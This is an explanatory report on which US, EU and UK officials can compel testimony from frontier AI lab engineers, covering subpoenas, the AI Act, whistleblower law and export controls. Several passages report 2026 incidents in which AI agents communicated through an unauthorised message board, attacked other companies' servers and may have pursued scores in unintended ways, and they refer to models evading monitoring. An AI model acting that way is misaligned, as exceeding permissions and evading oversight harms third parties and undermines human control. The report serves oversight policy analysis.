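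Twelve days later, the FTC began demanding testimony. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent demands to Anthropic executives and to individuals at other AI companies, but didn't identify those companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By November 4, the FTC had neither named the Anthropic executives nor given a date for their testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

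CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggested that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. This looks like a mistake, because FTC investigators take compelled testimony themselves, normally in private.

It is unclear whether any of the executives have detailed technical knowledge. Some lab executives are researchers, and a chief scientist may know a great deal about how a model was trained. Others would have to repeat what their staff told them. Because executives approve public claims, starting with them makes sense if the FTC mainly wants to know whether a company misled consumers, but less sense if it wants to reconstruct an incident hour by hour.

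Engineers could already help with one factual dispute. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that log reviews had shown AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own, Infobae reported. METR's assessment of the Hugging Face attack found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work independently, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Both could be true, because an agent pursuing a good score may do things nobody intended. The engineers who designed the test could explain what they intended and which warnings they saw.

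Infobae reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters the investigation also covers METR, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports the same. Curi's source expected later demands to third-party AI organisations but didn't name any. METR may therefore have to provide documents or testimony, although none of these reports describes a demand to it.

METR's researchers would be valuable witnesses because they don't work for a lab and have seen material that the public hasn't. METR is a non-profit, and the FTC Act mainly regulates businesses run for profit, but the FTC can question a witness it couldn't sue. Questioning them could have a considerable drawback, though. Labs mostly admit outside evaluators by choice, and a lab may show them less if it expects the government to question them afterwards.

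### Sworn testimony under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry and national defence, is unusual because CAISI's own department, Commerce, could use it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that it lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and that an executive order delegated this power to Commerce. The statute covers sworn testimony from "any person", so an engineer can be required to testify. It also covers inspecting premises, though after *Barlow's* an inspector would probably need a warrant if the lab objected.

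Commerce has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. As of mid-2024, its last such survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. The Biden administration relied on the same section when it ordered labs to report on training and safety tests. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described this as a survey too. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended that requirement but didn't change the statute.

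The power has several limits:

- The information must be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an inquiry into whether a model can attack power grids would fit better than one into chatbots and teenagers.
- Before an inquiry begins, officials must define its scope and purpose and check that no other agency already has adequate data.
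- A survey of the industry would also come under the Paperwork Reduction Act, with the delays that involves.

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act is about increasing production, not restricting it. Bullock and colleagues found this argument unconvincing, but nobody had tested it in court when they wrote. An order to testify would give a lab a stronger reason to sue than a questionnaire did. The government could reply that it was only collecting information and restricting nothing.

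The Act needs periodic renewal. The last multi-year renewal, passed in 2019, ran until September 2025, so the power now depends partly on what Congress has done since. Section 705 lasts longer than most of the Act because the President may use it while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. On that wording, it would last until September 2027 even without another renewal. A lab could still argue that, once most of the Act had lapsed, little remained for its staff's testimony to help administer.

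If the power does apply, a court can order a witness to testify, and wilful refusal can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. Using the power on individual engineers would be a large step for a department that relies on their employers to lend it models. The department seems most likely to do so after a serious incident, when a lab has already refused a voluntary request.

### Congress and the Hugging Face attack

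Congressional committees can summon almost anyone whose testimony could help them write or review laws. They don't need to suspect a violation, and they can ask about dangers that no law yet covers. This power would suit the questions that Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to ask, such as which new capabilities worry staff most.

A congressional committee can question a researcher at a public hearing or in a private deposition. House deposition rules have generally let a witness bring her own lawyers but kept out lawyers for anyone else. A deposition like this comes closer to direct access than most FTC testimony, unless she chooses the company's lawyer as her own. But committees can publish what they learn, so a lab would worry that its secrets could become public.

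A witness usually can't ask a court to block a congressional subpoena in advance. To challenge it, she has to refuse to comply and risk being charged with contempt, a crime. The full House or Senate normally has to refer the case before she can be prosecuted, and the Justice Department then decides whether to pursue it. The Senate can also ask a court to order her to comply. Under committee rules, a chairman may need a vote or the consent of the other party's senior member to issue a subpoena.

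The Senate's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began on September 9, 2026, when Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter with 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1. He also requested a wide range of documents on the incident and on OpenAI's policies, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). The request didn't require any researcher to testify.

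Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the attack, as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported. He also pointed out that the METR team could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity.

Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk notes that METR's assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour. METR's team spent six days at the company and looked mainly at activity from July 7 to July 13, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. Logs may show when a warning appeared on a screen, but Hawley would probably have to question the staff on duty to find out who noticed it and what they thought it meant.

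An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the day Hawley announced his inquiry, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, also made only a request when he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

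House members had already tried asking OpenAI for information and got little. They requested internal incident logs by August 24, and the company provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. As a member of the minority party, he couldn't issue a subpoena on his own. That may change in 2027 if Democrats take over the committees after their midterm gains.

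### State attorneys general

Most state attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before they sue. They moved faster than Congress after the Hugging Face attack, and some were already investigating OpenAI. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

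In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena later that month.

California is the state best placed to question engineers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. A state generally needs help from another state's courts to compel a witness who lives elsewhere. California's attorney general can summon witnesses and demand records, and can ask a state court to order compliance if someone refuses.

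California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. His complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta also alleges that the company withheld the full list of incidents it knew about.

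OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson said it had published technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the dispute. If Bonta's account is accurate, a company can receive a subpoena and still reveal little for weeks.

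The lawsuit alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The suit also gives Bonta another way to question staff. In a California civil case, one side can generally send a notice requiring the other side's employees to give depositions, without a separate subpoena for each. OpenAI's lawyers can attend and object, and a judge can limit the questions. But the suit makes informal conversations with staff harder, because Bonta's lawyers now have a weaker claim to the investigative exception to the no-contact rule.

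### What the state AI laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 doesn't give the office a right to interview anyone.

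The definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's servers might not meet either condition, and an engineer could be worried about behaviour that falls well short of both.

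New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53 but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits as well as reporting. An auditor may well interview engineers, but officials would receive the auditor's conclusions rather than the interviews themselves.

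None of the three appears to give officials a routine right to question technical staff, but they can help an investigator indirectly. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so if a lab's report looks doubtful, the attorney general can open an investigation and use his general powers to summon the people who know the facts. The state laws also protect some whistleblowers.

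Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced in October that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents, according to Curi, who doesn't identify the legal basis. A duty to notify the government wouldn't in itself oblige an engineer to explain what happened.

### Bills in Congress

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to supply information on request, including code, training data and model weights. Penalties would be at least $1 million a day. Officials would get far more information than they do now, but the items listed are materials, and a company could probably satisfy a request without letting officials choose which engineer to question.

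In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with Casar as the House sponsor, according to Business Standard. The regulator might need to interview staff to check that labs had stopped, but a pause would not automatically give it the power to do so.

Some company leaders also want stronger laws. On November 30 Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to halt dangerous development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The evaluators could speak to engineers every day, but whether officials heard what they learned would depend on whom the evaluators reported to.

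Congress could fill the gap by giving a technical agency a power the FTC already has, to take testimony from named people. It could limit that power to serious AI risks and let each witness have a lawyer who doesn't also represent the company. Labs would object to separate lawyers, and engineers might too if they had to pay for them. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

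## What European and British officials can demand, and from whom

The European Union's AI Office can demand information from a frontier lab and fine the lab if it refuses, which CAISI can't do. But the AI Act gives the office these powers over companies and their models, so a lab still decides which of its employees answer. British officials who test models can't demand anything, although other British regulators can summon a company's employees to interviews. Officials in Brussels and London also face the practical problem that most of the people they would want to question work in the United States.

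### The AI Act's powers in order of use

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes three formal powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can request information, evaluate a model, and require the company to change or withdraw it.

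Before using any of these powers, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the company. The dialogue is optional, and the Act sets no fine for declining it. Before an evaluation, it can cover internal testing, safeguards and other ways of reducing risk, which engineers know best. The European Commission says its AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025, a year before it could compel them to do anything. Officials are probably more likely to meet an engineer in these talks than at any later stage, though the company decides whether to bring one.

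Next, under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The company's legally authorised representatives must answer, or its lawyers may answer for them. The company is responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

The AI Office could use such a request to ask who ran a particular test and what they noticed. If the answer matters to compliance, the company would probably have to give it. But the office would receive the company's written account of what its engineers noticed, and the company's lawyers would have read that account first.

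If the information isn't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Article 92 of the Act lets officials request access through an API (a connection for sending the model queries) or through other technical means, including source code. The article covers access to the model and doesn't mention its developers.

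The last formal power comes from Article 93, which lets the European Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers during a dialogue with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. The company could perhaps offer regular access to its safety staff as part of the commitment, though the Commission would have to accept that having staff talk to officials helps to reduce the risk.

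The company, rather than the engineer, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model, as well as for breaching its main duties.

None of these provisions lets the AI Office question a named employee about a model. An official can invite an engineer to talk, but neither the engineer nor her employer has to agree.

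### Inspectors may question staff about AI systems

The AI Office can question staff, but this power covers only AI systems, which are products such as ChatGPT, and not the models they are built on. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, added on-site inspections to the AI Office's powers. During an inspection, officials may ask staff for "oral or written explanations" and record the answers, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*.

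The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This should include the labs' own chatbots. If someone obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the officials and can call the police. Where national law requires it, a judge first checks that any coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive.

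The questions must relate to the subject of the inspection. An inspector checking whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine could ask an engineer how that feature works. If the inspector then asked what an unreleased model had done in training, the company could object that the question was unrelated to the inspection. But some questions concern both the product and the model, such as why a chatbot's safeguards failed. Article 75a requires only that the answers be used for the purposes of the AI Act, so the AI Office could apparently use them in a case about the model too.

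The power to enter premises applies only in the EU, but the AI Office may also inspect remotely, and the clause on questioning staff has no territorial limit of its own. The office might therefore try to question an engineer in San Francisco by video call. It isn't clear that the Act allows this, and the office could not make her join.

### What competition law and the Digital Services Act add

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that member governments wanted the AI Office's inspectors to have powers comparable to those in competition law, including access to employees.

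EU competition law gives the Commission two ways to question people, both in Regulation 1/2003. Article 19 lets it interview anyone about the subject of an investigation if they consent. This explicit power matters even though interviews are voluntary, because officials know they may hold them, interviewees know why officials are asking, and the Commission has had to record the interviews since the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Intel v Commission*.

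Under Article 20, inspectors may ask "any representative or member of staff" to explain facts or documents related to the inspection, and may record the answers. If the Commission ordered the inspection by formal decision, it can fine the company up to 1% of its turnover for refusing to give a complete answer. Lawyers may attend, but inspectors will wait only briefly for them. The company can correct answers given by an employee who had no authority to speak for it. Under the Court of Justice's 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the Commission can't force a company to admit that it broke the law.

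The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, has nearly the same pair of powers. Article 68 allows interviews with people who consent, and Article 69 lets inspectors question staff at very large platforms and search engines. Inspectors can also require explanations of the company's algorithms and IT systems.

These powers might eventually apply to a lab. In spring 2026 the Commission said that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Inspectors could then ask OpenAI's European staff, for example, how ChatGPT handles illegal content. They would find it harder to justify questions about internal tests of an unreleased model.

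EU lawmakers therefore had recent examples to copy when they wrote the AI Act's rules on models, and again when they amended the Act in 2026. They gave inspectors the right to question staff about AI systems but not about models. One likely reason is that the Act grew out of product-safety law, in which officials mostly test the product and check its paperwork. That approach works well for household appliances but less well for a model whose developers may be unsure what it can do.

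A clause modelled on Article 19 would be a modest addition, since it would cover only people who agreed to talk. It wouldn't override an engineer's confidentiality agreement unless lawmakers added that too. But it would let the AI Office approach her without having to present the conversation as a dialogue with her employer.

### Access equal to an employee's

The Commission also had to write detailed rules on how evaluations and fines would work, and it published a draft in March 2026. Under the draft, officials could receive "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" (PPC Land, 2026). They could also order a company to switch off any logging of what they did with the model.

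The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European arm objected to both clauses. CCIA Europe (2026) called employee-level access a "dangerous precedent" that went far beyond similar EU rules, and wanted API access to be the preferred method. It also argued that companies need logs to keep a model secure, as the AI Act requires. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had a different objection, which was that a standard based on what employees can see varies from company to company, so a lab with strict internal restrictions might have to give officials less access.

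The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported both clauses. Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that some dangers don't show up through an API. He warned that a company that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. He asked for explicit access to versions of a model without its safety measures, because safeguards can hide what the model can do.

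The European Commission's final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), kept both clauses with changes. The rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Among the kinds of access officials may request | Still included, but any access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
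| Logging of officials' access | Company may have to "disable and remove" it | Company may have to "disable" it |
| Company's time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Company's objections to an outside expert | No formal procedure, CCIA Europe complained | Company may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | No declaration required, Uuk complained | Every expert must declare interests |

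The industry got more time and a clearer link between access and purpose, but officials kept the powers that mattered most to them. CCIA Europe had also asked the Commission to drop its power to order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. The Commission kept that power too, and a company that fears such an order has a strong reason to make its engineers available quickly.

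The dispute over logging is hard to settle in general. A company might not notice the theft of an official's login details without logs, but it can also use them to learn which dangers worry officials and prepare for the next evaluation. The final text lets officials have logging switched off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. One solution would be for the Commission to keep its own log and show it to the company afterwards.

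### Access to a system is not access to its builders

The clause on employee-level access gives officials the same permissions as employees, but no right to talk to the employees. An evaluator might be able to open the model's weights, inspect the servers it runs on and change its state during a conversation, and could learn things that no engineer had noticed.

An official with access to the model still couldn't learn why the team had abandoned a test, or whether the person who wrote the safety report believed its conclusion. Some of the answers might be in internal messages, but the regulation covers access to the model, and a company could reasonably argue that its staff's chats are not part of the model. Even full technical access can be confusing without help, because a lab's internal tools may have little documentation, and a strange log entry may be a sign of danger or a bug that everyone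 on the team knows about.

The AI Office has one possible way to turn access to a system into access to the company's staff. Companies must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an evaluation. If an evaluator can't use a company's tools without an explanation, the AI Office could argue that the company has to provide someone to explain them. The argument seems fairly good for questions about how to run the model, but weaker for questions about what managers knew. The company would still choose whom to send.

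The logging clause protects officials only while they use the model. If an evaluator asks an engineer about a particular safeguard, the regulation does not stop her employer from asking her afterwards what the evaluator wanted to know.

### From the spring talks to the first formal requests

Before August 2026, the Commission couldn't even see companies' models unless the companies agreed. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission hadn't yet decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would get access.

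Anthropic offered less. The Commission had met the company four or five times about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but had not reached a stage where its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, could "speculate on potential access or not". When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier didn't answer directly, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything. Neither report covers who attended the meetings or whether any engineers took part.

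On August 29, within a month of getting its new powers, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some on safety and security and others on copyright and training data, according to Mondaq. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests and that the Commission was in "close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' unauthorised attacks that summer.

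The Commission didn't publish the list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) adds Google DeepMind, citing unspecified reports. According to the round-up, officials wanted to know how the labs test models for cybersecurity risks, how they prevent models from taking unsanctioned actions, and what they do when a model escapes containment.

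Reports differ on how many companies received safety questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes replies from more than 30 companies on their safety and security measures, but Mondaq links the figure of 30 to the copyright requests. Mondaq's version seems more plausible because far fewer than 30 companies make the most advanced models.

In mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab48 reported. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. None of these accounts mentions a formal evaluation or an interview with an engineer. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would reduce its reliance on the labs' tests, though it would still need the labs' explanations.

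A lab can answer the question about escaped models by attaching its incident-response plan, which doesn't show whether anyone followed it. Officials can send further requests, but each answer comes from the company.

The AI Office is also limited by its staffing. Even if it could interview engineers, it would need enough specialists to understand the answers. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the most capable models small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Company employees can also approach the office themselves through a whistleblower channel.

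### British powers that don't cover frontier models

UK AISI has had better access to some models than the Commission, although no statute gives it any power over labs. In May 2026, when the Commission was still holding meetings about Mythos, UK AISI was the only public body in Europe that had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder. Companies may cooperate with UK AISI because it can't fine them and because they value its technical skill. But if a lab doesn't want an engineer to answer a question, UK AISI can't compel an answer.

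Other British regulators have much stronger powers. Under section 106 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require an employee of an online service it is investigating to attend an interview and answer questions. An employee who refuses without a reasonable excuse may be committing a crime. Employees don't have to reveal privileged communications with lawyers.

The Online Safety Act applies to some AI chatbots, such as those that search the web. Ofcom's investigations under the Act must concern the duties it sets out, which deal mainly with illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom could perhaps ask an engineer why a chatbot helped users find child abuse images, but not how much AI was speeding up her lab's research.

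Financial regulators have broader powers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets investigators for the Financial Conduct Authority question a person under investigation and people connected with them, including employees of a company under investigation. In some cases they can question anyone who may have relevant information. A court can punish a refusal as contempt, but prosecutors generally can't use compelled answers against the person who gave them.

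Most employees of British financial firms also have a personal duty to be "open and cooperative" with their regulators, even when they aren't under investigation. Employment contracts can't cancel this duty, and employers know about it when they hire. Engineers at frontier labs have no equivalent duty.

| Regime | Whom officials may question | Who can be punished for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | Nobody by name; the company answers requests | The company |
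| AI Act, AI systems | Staff, during an inspection | Probably the company |
| EU competition law and Digital Services Act, interviews | Anyone who consents | Nobody |
| EU competition law and Digital Services Act, inspections | Staff, about the subject of the inspection | The company |
| UK AISI | Anyone who agrees | Nobody |
| Online Safety Act | Employees of a service under investigation, among others | The individual |
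| UK financial regulation | Employees of a firm under investigation, and sometimes other witnesses | The individual |

The British powers are more useful for getting information from a particular person because she can't leave it to her employer to respond. They are also harsher, since an engineer could be punished over an incident that her managers caused. If Parliament wrote a similar power for frontier AI, it would have to decide whether that risk was fair to a junior researcher and whether she should have her own lawyer.

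### Questioning people in the United States

Even a new European or British statute would have limited effect on staff in America. Under international law, a government can't enforce its orders in another country without that country's consent. A European official may interview anyone in San Francisco who agrees to talk, but can't force an engineer there to answer.

The Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to summon people outside the UK, but Ofcom may struggle to enforce the summons. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, and its lawyer said it wouldn't pay. A frontier lab has more to lose in Britain than 4chan, including customers and offices, but an engineer in California who never travels there may have very little to lose.

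The labs have some technical staff in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British power to interview staff would cover many of its researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have smaller offices in London and in EU cities such as Dublin. But the person who knows what happened in a particular training run may well be in San Francisco, and a company worried about interviews could move sensitive work there.

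European officials could ask an American federal court to order someone in its district to testify. Section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code allows such orders when the testimony is for use in a foreign or international proceeding. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the section could cover a competition case before the European Commission. The chipmaker AMD had complained to the Commission about its rival Intel and wanted documents from Intel in California.

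The Supreme Court also held that the evidence need not be obtainable under the foreign authority's own law. The AI Office might therefore ask a judge in San Francisco to order testimony that it couldn't compel in Brussels, at least if it was considering a fine against the lab. The judge could refuse, for example because officials were trying to get round the limits of European law. The process wouldn't be quick either. The Commission told the Supreme Court in *Intel* that it didn't want such help, and the trial court later denied AMD's request.

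Foreign financial regulators can get testimony more easily because the US Securities and Exchange Commission can use its own powers to take it for them, even if nobody broke American law. Governments could agree on something similar for frontier AI, but they would first need an American agency that has the power to question engineers and is willing to do so for foreign regulators.

In practice, a foreign regulator can put more pressure on a company than on its engineers. The Commission can fine a lab on its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model from a large market. A lab might send researchers to Brussels to avoid either outcome. It would still choose whom to send, but officials could ask for the people who ran a particular test and note which of them didn't come.

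### When an answer counts as an export

US export controls can restrict what an engineer tells a foreign official, even if everyone involved wants to talk. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national or describing it aloud can count as an "export" even inside the United States. If the technology requires a licence, an American engineer in San Francisco may need one to explain it to a British official visiting her office.

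This applies only to controlled technology, and published information is generally exempt. An engineer who describes how to train a model might reveal controlled technology. One who says that the model tried to evade monitoring probably wouldn't, because that doesn't explain how to build the model. But engineers may not know which information is controlled, and the company's export lawyers have little reason to let them decide for themselves.

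The Commerce Department can also change the rules for one company suddenly, as it did in June 2026 by sending a letter that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Under that letter, British or European officials would presumably have needed a licence to test either model, even at Anthropic's invitation. An American engineer who had studied the models could still have met the officials, but would have had to be careful about demonstrating anything or explaining how it worked.

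Just as Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, a lab that received a similar letter about technical information might stop talking to all foreign officials until its lawyers had worked out which conversations it covered.

Commerce later withdrew the letter, so it no longer prevents anyone from using the models. But the department can still send another, and a lab planning regular interviews with UK AISI or the AI Office would have to allow for that. The US government could reduce the uncertainty by authorising labs in advance to discuss safety findings with named officials from allied governments. Export rules already contain exceptions for some transfers to allied governments, though Commerce can override them in a letter to a particular company. An advance authorisation would be most useful if it covered spoken explanations as well as access to the models.

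## Staff who go to the government themselves

An engineer at a frontier lab can approach the government without being asked. If she reports the right kind of problem to the right body, her report is a protected disclosure, and her employer may not lawfully punish her for it, whatever her contract says. This protection comes from several laws, most of them written for other industries. One of the most useful comes from financial regulation.

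### The rule against impeding reports

The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to talk directly to SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. A company may not enforce, or threaten to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a conversation. The main exception covers information that lawyers get by representing a client.

A company can break this rule without silencing anyone. In June 2021 the SEC penalised Guggenheim Securities, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself and its clients), because of its compliance manual. According to the National Law Review, the manual said employees were "strictly prohibited from initiating contact with any Regulator" on any subject without approval from the legal or compliance department. Employees had to sign a promise to follow the manual, and training sessions in 2018 and 2019 repeated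 the ban.

The SEC knew of no employee who had kept quiet because of Guggenheim's manual, or of any case in which the firm had enforced the ban, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Settles Charges Against Investment Firm for Violating Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2021). Guggenheim still paid $208,912, without admitting or denying the findings, and rewrote the manual. Some later penalties were much larger, such as the $18 million that J.P. Morgan Securities paid in January 2024 over agreements that discouraged clients from approaching the SEC.

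A lab whose handbook requires staff to get permission before contacting any regulator therefore probably breaks the SEC's rule. The SEC would not have to show that the requirement had kept any engineer quiet. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of having such a requirement, which its current policy rules out. Outsiders can't check the policies that other large labs keep private.

The Guggenheim case has limited reach, though. The firm's ban covered every regulator and every subject, but the SEC could object only because it might stop staff from reporting securities violations. Congress authorised the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as part of a programme to catch securities fraud, and the SEC has no general power over company secrecy. A lab could exempt reports to the SEC from its restrictions and still make engineers ask permission before talking to CAISI about a safety test. Enforcement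 also depends on the SEC's priorities. Simpson Thacher notes that, before 2021, the SEC had last brought such a case in January 2017.

A safety problem can become a securities problem if the company misled investors about it. Suppose a lab tells investors that it never releases a model that fails its safety tests, and an engineer knows that it has released one. She can report that to the SEC even if the lab's shares don't trade publicly, because securities fraud laws also cover private sales of shares. She would have a much weaker case if the lab had promised only to take safety seriously.

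Companies can be punished for breaking the rule, but it doesn't provide compensation for workers. A separate section of Dodd-Frank lets a whistleblower sue for her job back and twice her lost pay. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this section protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The agency now requires the report to be in writing. An engineer who only complains to her manager, or only phones the SEC, may not qualify.

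### Immunity for trade secrets

A company can also sue an engineer for revealing trade secrets, even if she never signed a confidentiality agreement. Congress created an exception in 2016. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

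The official who receives the secret doesn't have to work for an enforcement agency under the section, so a CAISI scientist should count. An official from UK AISI or the EU's AI Office probably doesn't, because neither body is part of US federal, state or local government.

The section is much stricter about purpose. An engineer isn't reporting a suspected violation if she explains a training method because an official is curious about it, or if she describes a frightening but legal experiment. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files or prevent her employer from firing her.

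An engineer who claims the immunity may have to prove her purpose in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts let the case continue because the employee had not yet shown what he meant to do with the documents. An engineer who copies a whole folder just in case could have the same difficulty.

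### From report to remedy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has detailed rules for whistleblowers at frontier labs. It gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who works on training speed and notices something alarming may not. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

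The employee must then have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting, for example by publishing a false statement about a catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies whether or not anyone has broken a law. Her belief can be wrong, provided it was reasonable.

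However, the law counts a danger as catastrophic only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something specific, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that drives individual users to suicide wouldn't meet this test, even if hundreds died in separate incidents.

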